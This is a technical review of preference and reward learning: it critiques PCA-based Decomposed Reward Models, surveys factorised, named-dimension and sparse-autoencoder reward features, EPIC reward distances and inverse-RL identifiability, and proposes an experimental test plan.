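Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, apply PCA to 550,000 comparisons and call the result Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs). People made some of the choices, and GPT models made others.

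1. Run the prompt x with each answer y through a language model or an existing reward model, and record the output of its second-to-last layer. This embedding φ(x,y) has 2,048 numbers for Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama3-8B.
2. Subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's to get a difference vector z.
3. Run PCA on the table of differences, with one row per comparison.
4. Keep the 50 components with the largest eigenvalues, and treat each component wⱼ as a reward, wⱼ·φ(x,y). The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so include each component's reverse as well, which makes 100 rewards.
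5. For a new user, compute each reward's average loss Lⱼ over a few of the user's choices, where the loss on one choice is −log σ(wⱼ·z). Give each reward the coefficient kⱼ = exp(−Lⱼ) / Σ exp(−Lₘ), and add up the rewards with these coefficients.

The quantity exp(−Lⱼ) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that reward j assigns to the user's actual choices. If a component gives each of these choices a probability of 0.9, its reverse gives each 0.1, so the component's net weight is proportional to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A component that gives each choice 0.6 has a net weight proportional to 0.2, and one that gives each 0.5 has a net weight of zero. The coefficient serves as both the importance rating and the weight, so no later fit can undo it, whereas a later fit can undo ratings that only scale the features.

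The method takes little compute. Luo and colleagues report that PCA took less than a minute without a graphics processor, while training a reward model based on Llama3-8B takes one to two hours with a graphics processor.

### The best single components

Luo and colleagues first compared the 100 component rewards individually with a single trained head, which is one set of weights fitted to the same comparisons on top of the same embeddings. They tested them on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and on RPR, a personalised benchmark that covers qualities such as humour and scientific rigour. The table gives the share of comparisons that each reward predicted correctly with Gemma-2B.

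| Test | Single trained head | Best component |
|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 |
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.759 | 0.745 |
| RPR overall | 0.714 | 0.735 |
| RewardBench overall | 0.733 | 0.735 |

The overall gains are small, despite large gains on some individual qualities. With Llama3-8B, overall accuracy on RPR even fell, from 0.853 for the trained head to 0.839 for the best component.

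Luo and colleagues used the test data to pick the best component for each row, which inflates the component's score. Each RPR quality has little more than 80 comparisons. With 85 comparisons, the best of 100 rewards that guess at random would get about 64% right on average. Random guessing therefore can't explain the 0.964 on humour, but a random direction in the embedding space could do better than guessing because the embedding already separates different kinds of answers. A fair comparison would also use the test data to pick the best of 100 random directions.

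The components also do not match the qualities one to one. One component scored best on both humour and user-friendliness, and another on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes DRMs as highly interpretable, but Luo and colleagues did not examine the components individually to find out what each represents.

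### Adapting to a new user

The test of step 5 is fairer because it sets the coefficients from a few comparisons and includes random directions as a baseline. Luo and colleagues used five comparisons for each RPR quality and fifteen for each RewardBench category, and repeated this with 20 samples of comparisons. For the random baselines, they applied the same weighting rule to 100 directions drawn from a uniform or a Gaussian distribution.

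| Benchmark and embedding model | Single trained head | Random, uniform | Random, Gaussian | DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma-2B | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| RPR, Llama3-8B | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| RPR, Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.746 | 0.630 | not given | 0.796 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| RewardBench, Llama3-8B | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.759 | 0.770 | not given | 0.830 |

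(The trained head for Llama3-8B has slightly different scores here than in the test of single components.)

Principal components beat random directions in every row, so PCA helps. But on RPR with Gemma-2B, uniform random directions achieve 72% of the improvement over the trained head. Much of that improvement therefore comes from access to five of the user's choices, which the trained head lacks. On RewardBench with Llama3-8B, the gain over the trained head is 0.014, about the same as the standard deviation across samples.

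The random baseline's results are unstable. In thousands of dimensions, uniform and Gaussian directions behave almost identically if both distributions are centred on zero. Yet the uniform directions scored 0.077 higher than the Gaussian ones on RPR with Gemma-2B and 0.052 lower with Llama3-8B. The particular directions drawn may matter a lot, or the uniform distribution may not have been centred. The DRM also has an advantage over the random baselines because its useless components cancel against their reverses, while the baselines apparently used 100 separate directions, which would not cancel.

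Luo and colleagues also misstate one comparison. They report that the DRM on Gemma-2-9b-it outperformed the trained head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR. Their own results show that these are the gains over random directions, and that the gains over the trained head are 9.4% and 6.7%.

The "users" in these tests are benchmark categories. For example, five comparisons about humour represent a person who wants humour, and the remaining humour comparisons test the result. A real person's choices would mix several qualities and contain mistakes, so five of them would probably reveal less. Even in these simpler tests, performance was unstable with three comparisons, and using fewer components sometimes helped.

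### Why the derivation fails

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect principal components to capture preferences. They assume that the differences are centred, so that E[z] = 0, and look for the w that maximises

J(w) = E[log σ(w·z)] − λ‖w‖²

where λ is positive. At the maximum the gradient is zero. For small t they replace 1 − σ(t) with 1/2 + ct, where c is a constant, and obtain

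cΣw = 2λw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. This resembles the eigenvector equation in PCA, but they never work out c. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so c = −1/4, and the equation becomes Σw = −8λw. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0.

Expanding the objective itself leads to the same conclusion. For small t, log σ(t) ≈ −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8, and therefore

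E[log σ(w·z)] ≈ −log 2 + w·E[z]/2 − E[(w·z)²]/8

Centring removes the middle term. The last term then subtracts one eighth of the variance along w from the objective. If w must have length 1, the best choice is the direction of least variance, which is PCA's last component. With the penalty, the best choice is w = 0. This second result holds without the approximation because log σ is concave, so its average cannot exceed its value at the average input, log σ(0) = −log 2, and w = 0 attains that value.

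Luo and colleagues caution that the relationship is approximate and that preference learning is not equivalent to PCA. But the argument would fail even with a more accurate approximation, because the sign is wrong.

Centring removes the mean difference, which shows what people prefer. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, correctness and length, and four comparisons give the differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 1) and (1, −1), each taken as the chosen answer minus the rejected one. People chose the more correct answer every time, regardless of length. After centring, the correctness column is all zeros, so length holds all the variance and becomes the first component. On the original differences, a weight of 1 on correctness gives an average log-probability of −0.31. A weight of 1 on length gives −1.18, which is worse than the −0.69 from a reward of zero.

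PCA without centring would not solve the problem. It depends only on the average of zzᵀ, the table of products of the entries of z. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z, which leaves every product unchanged, so this version of PCA would find the same components if every person had made the opposite choice. In the example, it still ranks length first, because the average square is 5 for length and 1 for correctness.

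### Why the method can still work

The first component had the highest overall accuracy on both benchmarks, for both Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B. Luo and colleagues take this as support for their derivation. They used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library, which centre the data. Without centring, the average difference would add to the variance in the preferred direction, which could partly explain the result. In a mailing-list reply, *unclear help file for sklearn.decomposition.pca*, Roman (2017) gives code that reproduces the library's PCA by first subtracting each column's mean. Luo and colleagues also timed an incremental version for larger data sets, and scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.IncrementalPCA* documentation describes its input as centred but not scaled.

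A likelier explanation is that the Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B embeddings came from existing reward models, which had already been trained to separate good answers from bad ones with a single weighted sum of the embedding. That training can spread answers far apart in one direction, which PCA then finds. In that case, the first component recovers a preference the model had already learned. Gemma-2-9b-it was not a reward model, so its results are better evidence for PCA, although instruction tuning may also have shaped its embeddings.

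There is a simpler explanation than the derivation for why step 5 works. For any component w and its reverse, the ratio of their coefficients is exp(average of w·z), averaged over the user's choices. So if the method only rescales the differences beforehand, the net weight on a component is positive exactly when the user's average difference points the same way as the component. This average contains the preference information that centring removed from the PCA table.

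PCA would then contribute by providing good directions for describing the user's average difference. A hundred random directions in 2,048 dimensions capture about 5% of a vector's squared length on average. The first 50 principal components capture more of the differences between answers than any other 50 directions. But step 5 cannot recover a preference that lies outside those components.

### Learning the directions from users' choices

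If the data record which user made each choice, a designer can look for directions that explain the choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) builds a table with one row per user, one column per pair of answers, and the user's choice in each known entry. A singular value decomposition of this table gives initial user weights and an initial set of rewards for each pair. A neural network learns to predict these rewards from the answers, and further training adjusts the network and the user weights together. A difference in length that doesn't affect anyone's choices creates no consistent pattern in this table, even if it is the largest source of variation in the embeddings.

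*LoRe* (2025) also learns a small set of shared rewards from many users. For a new user, it keeps those rewards fixed and fits only the weights, as BASIS does for a new expert. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) objects that such methods estimate each user's weights in isolation and treat the estimate as certain, which is risky when a user has made few choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what the whole population prefers from how individuals differ, and reports more accurate predictions than LoRe.

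### Dimensions with names

Principal components and learned rewards have no names, so people find them hard to rate. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) start with names and then look for the matching directions.

1. Sample pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Ask a language model for reasons to choose each option.
3. Have it group the reasons into K dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
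4. Have it judge which option in a pair ranks higher on each dimension, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to these judgments to give every option a score.
5. For each dimension, use ridge regression to find the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores.

The method was applied to moral dilemmas, films, wines and language-model answers. The dimensions for the answers included conciseness, structure, clarity and depth. The variance captured by these dimensions was then compared with the variance captured by the same number of principal components, which is the most that number of dimensions can capture.

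| Domain | Dimensions | Variance captured | Share of PCA's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% |
| Language-model answers | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% |

Fifteen principal components capture about 43% of the variance in language-model answers, while the named dimensions capture 6%. Some of the variance that the named dimensions miss may be irrelevant to preferences. The calculation draws two answers independently from the whole collection, so it can include differences in topic that never arise between two answers to the same prompt. But the language model may also have overlooked qualities people care about.

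Predicting people's choices is a better test, and Wojtowicz and colleagues ran it for moral dilemmas and films, with 450 and 449 participants who each made 20 choices. Among participants who gave no other feedback, a reward fitted on the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than one fitted on ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Across all participants, the named dimensions also predicted choices better than ten principal components for dilemmas and about equally well for films, even though they captured roughly half as much variance. This is direct evidence that variance is a poor guide to which dimensions matter. Nobody has run the same test on language-model answers, where the named dimensions capture the least variance and overlap the most.

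Because the features have names, people can also correct the ratings. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the choice implied, such as that they liked emotional depth in a film. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The method turned these answers into a prior centred on the stated preferences, so the feedback supplied the sign and size of each preference, which a non-negative rating lacks.

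| Feedback | Dilemmas: change in accuracy | Films: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

These changes are relative to the named dimensions without feedback. After the experiment, Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the strength of the prior by cross-validation, which usually favoured a weaker prior than the one they had used during the experiment. The feedback helped most when participants had made few choices, as one would expect of a prior.

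In all four cases, participants favored the preference summaries that used their feedback. This includes the keep-or-remove version for films, which did not improve accuracy. People's approval of a readable summary is therefore weak evidence that the underlying reward is right.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder also produces features that people can try to name, but it starts from the model's own activations. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it encodes each embedding as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero for any one input. It might turn an embedding of 4,096 numbers into 60,000 features but use only a few dozen of them to describe each answer.

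*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts the encoder of a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model. The final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the sparse features, and the model is trained on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. A designer can trace an answer's score to the few features that were active and change the score by editing their weights. In a case study, editing the weights on safety-related features shifted scores on the targeted data but barely changed them on the original data.

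The program fits the weights on these features directly to people's choices, unlike those on the principal components in a DRM. But the autoencoder learns the features without using those choices, so, like an ordinary autoencoder, it may miss small differences that matter. The long list also brings back the problem of too many features.

*SAFER* (2025) adds an explicit importance rating. It applies a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model and uses comparisons about safety to find candidate features. It keeps those with the highest relevance rating, 5, and labels them as safety-related. It then tests the features by using them to corrupt or clean a training set in a targeted way. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it checks whether the features help control what a reward model learns.

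A feature's label alone can be misleading. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), even the features that best separated two classes of examples had average activations that differed by only about 0.1 between the classes, and many features showed differences of this size. One of them responded clearly to mathematical symbols. Another responded to words such as "think", "formula" and "must", but also to common function words, so its meaning was uncertain. The paper does not claim that either feature causes the model's reasoning.

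## Testing whether the recovered reward is better

Three measures can test whether compressing, rating and fitting produce a better reward than learning without those steps. The learned policy's return under the true reward shows how well the policy performs where it was tested. The distance between the learned and true rewards shows how much of the expert's preferences the fit recovered. Behaviour in a changed environment shows whether the reward still works on roads the expert never drove. The CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot scores are returns, and the 10.6% gain that Chen and colleagues reported also describes performance.

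### Why a good return is not enough

Suppose that passing a slow car adds 1 through the features that survived compression, a collision subtracts 10, and staying behind is worth 0. If a pass ends in a collision with probability p, its true value is 1 − 10p. On a dry road with p = 0.02, this is 0.8, so passing is the right choice. If the recovered reward has lost its collision term, the pass is worth 1 and the choice is the same. Both rewards therefore produce the same policy on dry roads, and comparing returns there can't distinguish them, however many test drives are run.

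On an icy road with p = 0.3, the true value of passing is −2, but the reward without the collision term gives 1. The two rewards lead to different choices when p is above 0.1, so a test has to include such a road to reveal the error.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that judging a reward by the policy it produces can give a false positive, where a wrong reward produces the right behaviour. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the worst option. There can also be a false negative if the reward is right but the reinforcement-learning program fails to optimise it.

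### Measuring the distance between rewards

Gleave and colleagues propose EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between rewards R(s,a,s′) that may depend on the next state s′. Computing it requires no policy training.

1. Remove any shaping by replacing each reward with

   C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

   where S, S′ and A are independent random draws of two states and an action. If someone has added γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward, the averages cancel it exactly.
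2. Collect transitions from a coverage distribution, such as the transitions of a random policy, and compute both adjusted rewards on each one.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two lists. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 between rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive factor, and 1 between exact opposites. The shaping term here uses the actual next state, so it leaves the best policy unchanged under any transition probabilities. Within one environment, rewards that differ in other ways can also explain the same behaviour, so a reward can explain every demonstration and still have a positive EPIC distance from the true one.

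The passing example has a single decision with nothing after it, so the first step only subtracts a constant. The true reward is 0 for staying, 1 for a safe pass and −9 for a crash, while the learned reward is 0, 1 and 1. Suppose half the transitions in the coverage distribution are passes. If 2% of those passes end in a crash, the correlation is 0.37 and the distance is 0.56, although passing is the better choice under both rewards at that crash rate. If 30% end in a crash, the distance is 0.80. But if the coverage comes from an expert who never crashes, the two rewards are equal on every transition covered, so the distance is zero.

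Gleave and colleagues give a similar case on a three-by-three grid. Two rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy when moves always succeed, yet their EPIC distance is 0.27. When the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a fall, which carries a penalty of 4.

They also tested learned rewards in PointMaze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained new policies on each reward, averaged the true returns over nine seeds (runs with different random numbers), and repeated this in a maze with the wall moved.

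| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
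| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two AIRL rewards, the only ones in the table learned by IRL, were far from the true reward, and new policies trained on them did badly. Yet the policies that AIRL trained alongside those rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Scoring only those policies would have made IRL look successful, so a fair test is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it from scratch.

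Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot, which gives a higher reward than the goal and which neither the random policy nor the expert is likely to visit. The measure detected the error only when the coverage mixed expert and random moves, because the expert's moves often took the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it off the usual path. A missing collision penalty is the same kind of error, so the coverage has to include crashes.

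A small EPIC distance also limits the loss from using the learned reward. If K is the largest factor by which either reward's optimal policy visits a transition more often than the coverage distribution does, the loss under the true reward R is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance. The bound holds in unseen environments too, provided the coverage includes the transitions that occur there. It is loose, however. If every reward is 1 or −1, no two policies can differ by more than 2/(1 − γ), so even with K at its minimum of 1 the bound adds nothing unless D is below 0.125.

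Two later papers criticise EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that it evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that, for any metric of EPIC's type, a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. For example, two rewards can share a large term that depends on the next state and averages to zero under the actual transition probabilities. This term does not affect any policy's value, but it dominates the correlation that EPIC measures, so the distance between the rewards can be close to zero even if they rank policies in opposite orders. EPIC is therefore useful alongside tests of behaviour but cannot replace them.

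### What demonstrations can determine

A learned reward may be far from the true one because the method is poor or because the demonstrations contain too little information to identify it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much of the reward can be recovered when the expert follows the maximum-entropy model and the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n entries remain free. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no estimator can narrow the reward down further from one expert's data alone, because all the rewards consistent with the expert's policy produce data with the same distribution.

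Cao and colleagues also prove that a second environment can remove this freedom, except for a constant added to every reward, if the driver has the same reward in both environments and the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the intuition for how much they must differ. Identification fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same new reward in both.

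The passing example shows how a second road helps. Let u be the weight on passing and c the weight on a collision, with the value of staying behind fixed at 0. In the maximum-entropy model, the log-odds of passing are u + pc. A driver with the true weights passes 69% of the time on the dry road and 12% on the icy one, which gives two equations:

- u + 0.02c = 0.8
- u + 0.3c = −2

The dry-road equation alone is consistent with u = 0.8 and no collision penalty. Together, the equations give c = −10 and u = 1.

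The roads must differ enough in p because we can only estimate these log-odds from demonstrations. If the estimated difference between the log-odds is off by 0.1, c is off by about 0.36. If the second road had p = 0.03 instead of 0.3, the same error would put c off by 10, which is as large as the true weight.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check the general condition by computing the rank of a matrix. For each action a, the matrix has a block of rows containing I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. Its 2n columns correspond to the unknown values of the n states in each environment, and the rank is one less than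 2n because the constant remains undetermined.

The environments can be identical if the experts discount the future differently. The differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, must then have rank n − 1. On a two-lane road with the actions "stay" and "switch", the difference between the two matrices has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its rank is 1, which is enough for two lanes, so a patient and an impatient driver with the same preferences would reveal the reward. Rolland and colleagues caution that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can easily change a rank, so they give a separate condition for that case.

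They also show that a shorter list of features makes the reward easier to identify, which supports compression. But their theorem assumes that the listed features can express the true reward. If the list contains only the gain from passing, the dry-road data determine a unique weight of 0.8 for it. That reward predicts that the driver will pass 69% of the time on ice, but the correct figure is 12%.

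Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered from demonstrations, however many environments the experts drive in. If the driver's actions do not affect a variable such as the weather, no driver's behaviour can reveal how much the driver dislikes rain itself. This is a problem only when someone uses the reward to decide when to travel, because that choice affects whether the driver encounters rain.

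Demonstrations from drivers of different quality can also narrow the range of possible rewards, even on the same road. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assign each demonstrator an upper limit on how far they fall short of the best policy, then keep only the rewards that respect every limit. Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. However, a reckless driver with a high limit rules out very few rewards, and a reward that is equal everywhere respects every limit, however many drivers are added. Kim and colleagues therefore need further rules to choose a useful reward from the set.

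### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Changing the friction or traffic in a simulator is easier than collecting demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose the next environment from a fixed set. The method first cycles through the set to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then calculates how sensitive the best policy in each environment is to changes in the weights, and requests a demonstration where behaviour depends strongly on weights that are still uncertain. On the highway, this would favour an icy road once there was plenty of dry-road data.

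Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial phase, the worst loss across the set of environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n for n rounds of demonstrations, and that this rate does not depend on the number of environments. An environment outside the set may have an additional loss from weights that none of the available environments can reveal, and more demonstrations from the same set do not reduce this loss.

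They tested this on random decision problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 seeds.

| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
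| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the set | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, IRL did worse in new environments than copying the expert's actions. It transferred better, which is the usual argument for learning a reward, only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Active choice helped most when the set was uneven.

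In a second test with 100 mazes, the version without an initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often chose mazes where no goal was reachable. An expert who moves at random in such a maze shows that the other squares are all worth the same.

The proof does not cover the version that did best, and the largest test had only 49 states. The method also assumes that someone already knows the features and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. For example, it can choose a road that reveals the collision weight only if collisions are among the known features.

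### Variables the expert saw but the data lack

Even a varied set of roads may not help if the log omits something the driver responded to. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, even though every decision was right.

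A policy that acts on such a reward can perform much worse than the expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a one-step example with a hidden variable, in which the expert earns an average reward of α. Any policy appears to match this average under the standard calculation, but the policy that IRL returns earns half as much.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information the learner may be missing. They fit an ordinary reward and freeze it, then look for the smallest adjustments to it, separate for each recorded run, that make the expert's actions appear optimal. The total size of these adjustments is their measure of the missing information. In simulated navigation, the total was 1.2 when they hid one yes-or-no fact that governed one decision, 1.1 when the hidden fact governed two decisions, and 2.7 when they hid two independent facts.

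They also applied the method to records of low blood pressure treatment in intensive care. The size of the adjustments was 13.7 when the learner saw only the time, 13.6 with added features that predict treatment poorly, and 5.6 with all recorded features. The measure therefore responds to relevant information rather than to the number of features. With all features, the adjustments also raised the share of correctly predicted treatments from 63% to 89%. This is weaker evidence, because the method can fit up to 120 extra numbers to each patient's own treatments. The method also assumes that the experts acted almost optimally, and it cannot recover the missing variable.

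Compression can hide a variable from the learner, as an incomplete log does. A designer could run this method on both the raw measurements and the abstract features. If the adjustments are larger with the abstract features, the compression has probably removed something the expert used.

### Features that only seem to matter

A learner can also rely on a feature that merely accompanies what the person wants. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and describes a related failure in a video game. Agents trained with the coin always on the right can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

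Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks. They trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 comparisons generated from the true reward. The learned rewards were right on 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, trained on true reward | Success, trained on learned reward |
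|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

In each task, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it higher than the policy trained on the true reward. This shows that the reward itself was wrong, because if training had merely failed, the latter would have scored higher. The reaching robot spun around quickly because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. In most training runs the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward favoured a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed it.

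These results partly support short feature lists. Removing joint angles and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them were left in. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was a relevant one. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. Leaving out a relevant feature was also harmful, as success at feeding fell from 97% to 4% when the reward's inputs excluded information about the food.

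Tien and colleagues also found that the ranking of rewards by EPIC distance can reverse depending on the data used to measure it. Rewards learned from noisy choices were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect choices on the training data, but further away on the states that the trained policies visited. The experiments used artificial preferences rather than demonstrations, and the main results average only three seeds.

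### A test plan for extraction and ratings

A simulated highway with a known true reward would allow a direct test of Chen and colleagues' proposal. The test would mainly compare four conditions, with the same fitting program in each.

| | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-listed features | Ordinary IRL | Effect of ratings alone |
| Extracted features | Effect of extraction alone | Full method |

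All four are necessary. If ratings add 6 points to the return with extracted features and 7 with hand-listed ones, they are useful, but not especially so with extracted features. Whoever lists the features by hand should not know the true reward, and the ratings should be final before anyone sees the test results. The fitting program must also penalise or limit the weights, because an unrestricted fit would cancel positive ratings.

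Three controls rule out simpler explanations:

- Using all raw measurements shows whether reducing their number helps at all.
- Random projections with as many dimensions as the extracted features show whether PCA finds better directions than chance. This needs many draws, since a single one can be unusually good or bad.
- Shuffled ratings keep the same numbers but assign them to the wrong features. If they help as much as the real ones, the gain comes from shrinking the weights and not from knowing which features matter.

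Each condition should run with, for example, 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, because ratings should help most when data are scarce. All conditions should use the same demonstrations within each seed, so that the report can include a confidence interval for the difference between them. If s is the standard deviation across seeds, a 95% interval for an average extends about 2.5s either way with three seeds, 0.8s with nine and 0.5s with twenty.

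For each learned reward, the tester would train a new policy and record its true return on roads with crash probabilities of 0.02 and 0.3. Passing is worthwhile at 0.02 but not at 0.3. The tester should compute EPIC distances on a mixture of expert driving, random driving and driving by the newly trained policies. With real drivers there is no true reward to compare with, but the tester can still check how well the learned reward predicts their choices on a different road.

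Published studies cover parts of this plan.

| Part of the plan | Closest published test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted features, with and without ratings | Chen and colleagues, simulated driving | Hand-listed features |
| Hand-listed inputs, with and without ratings | Hwang and colleagues, robot arm with masks | Extracted features and shuffled masks |
| Extracted against named features | Wojtowicz and colleagues, dilemmas and films | Demonstrations and a known true reward |
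| All features | Baimukashev and colleagues, control tasks | Extraction and ratings |
| Random projections | Luo and colleagues, language-model answers | Demonstrations |
| Uninformative ratings | Skinner and colleagues, regression | IRL |

Haug and colleagues also tested random projections, using demonstrations in a grid, but did not compare them with PCA. Wojtowicz and colleagues came closest to testing the four core conditions. They compared named features with people's corrections, named features without corrections, and principal components without corrections. They did not test principal components with ratings, the combination that Chen and colleagues proposed.
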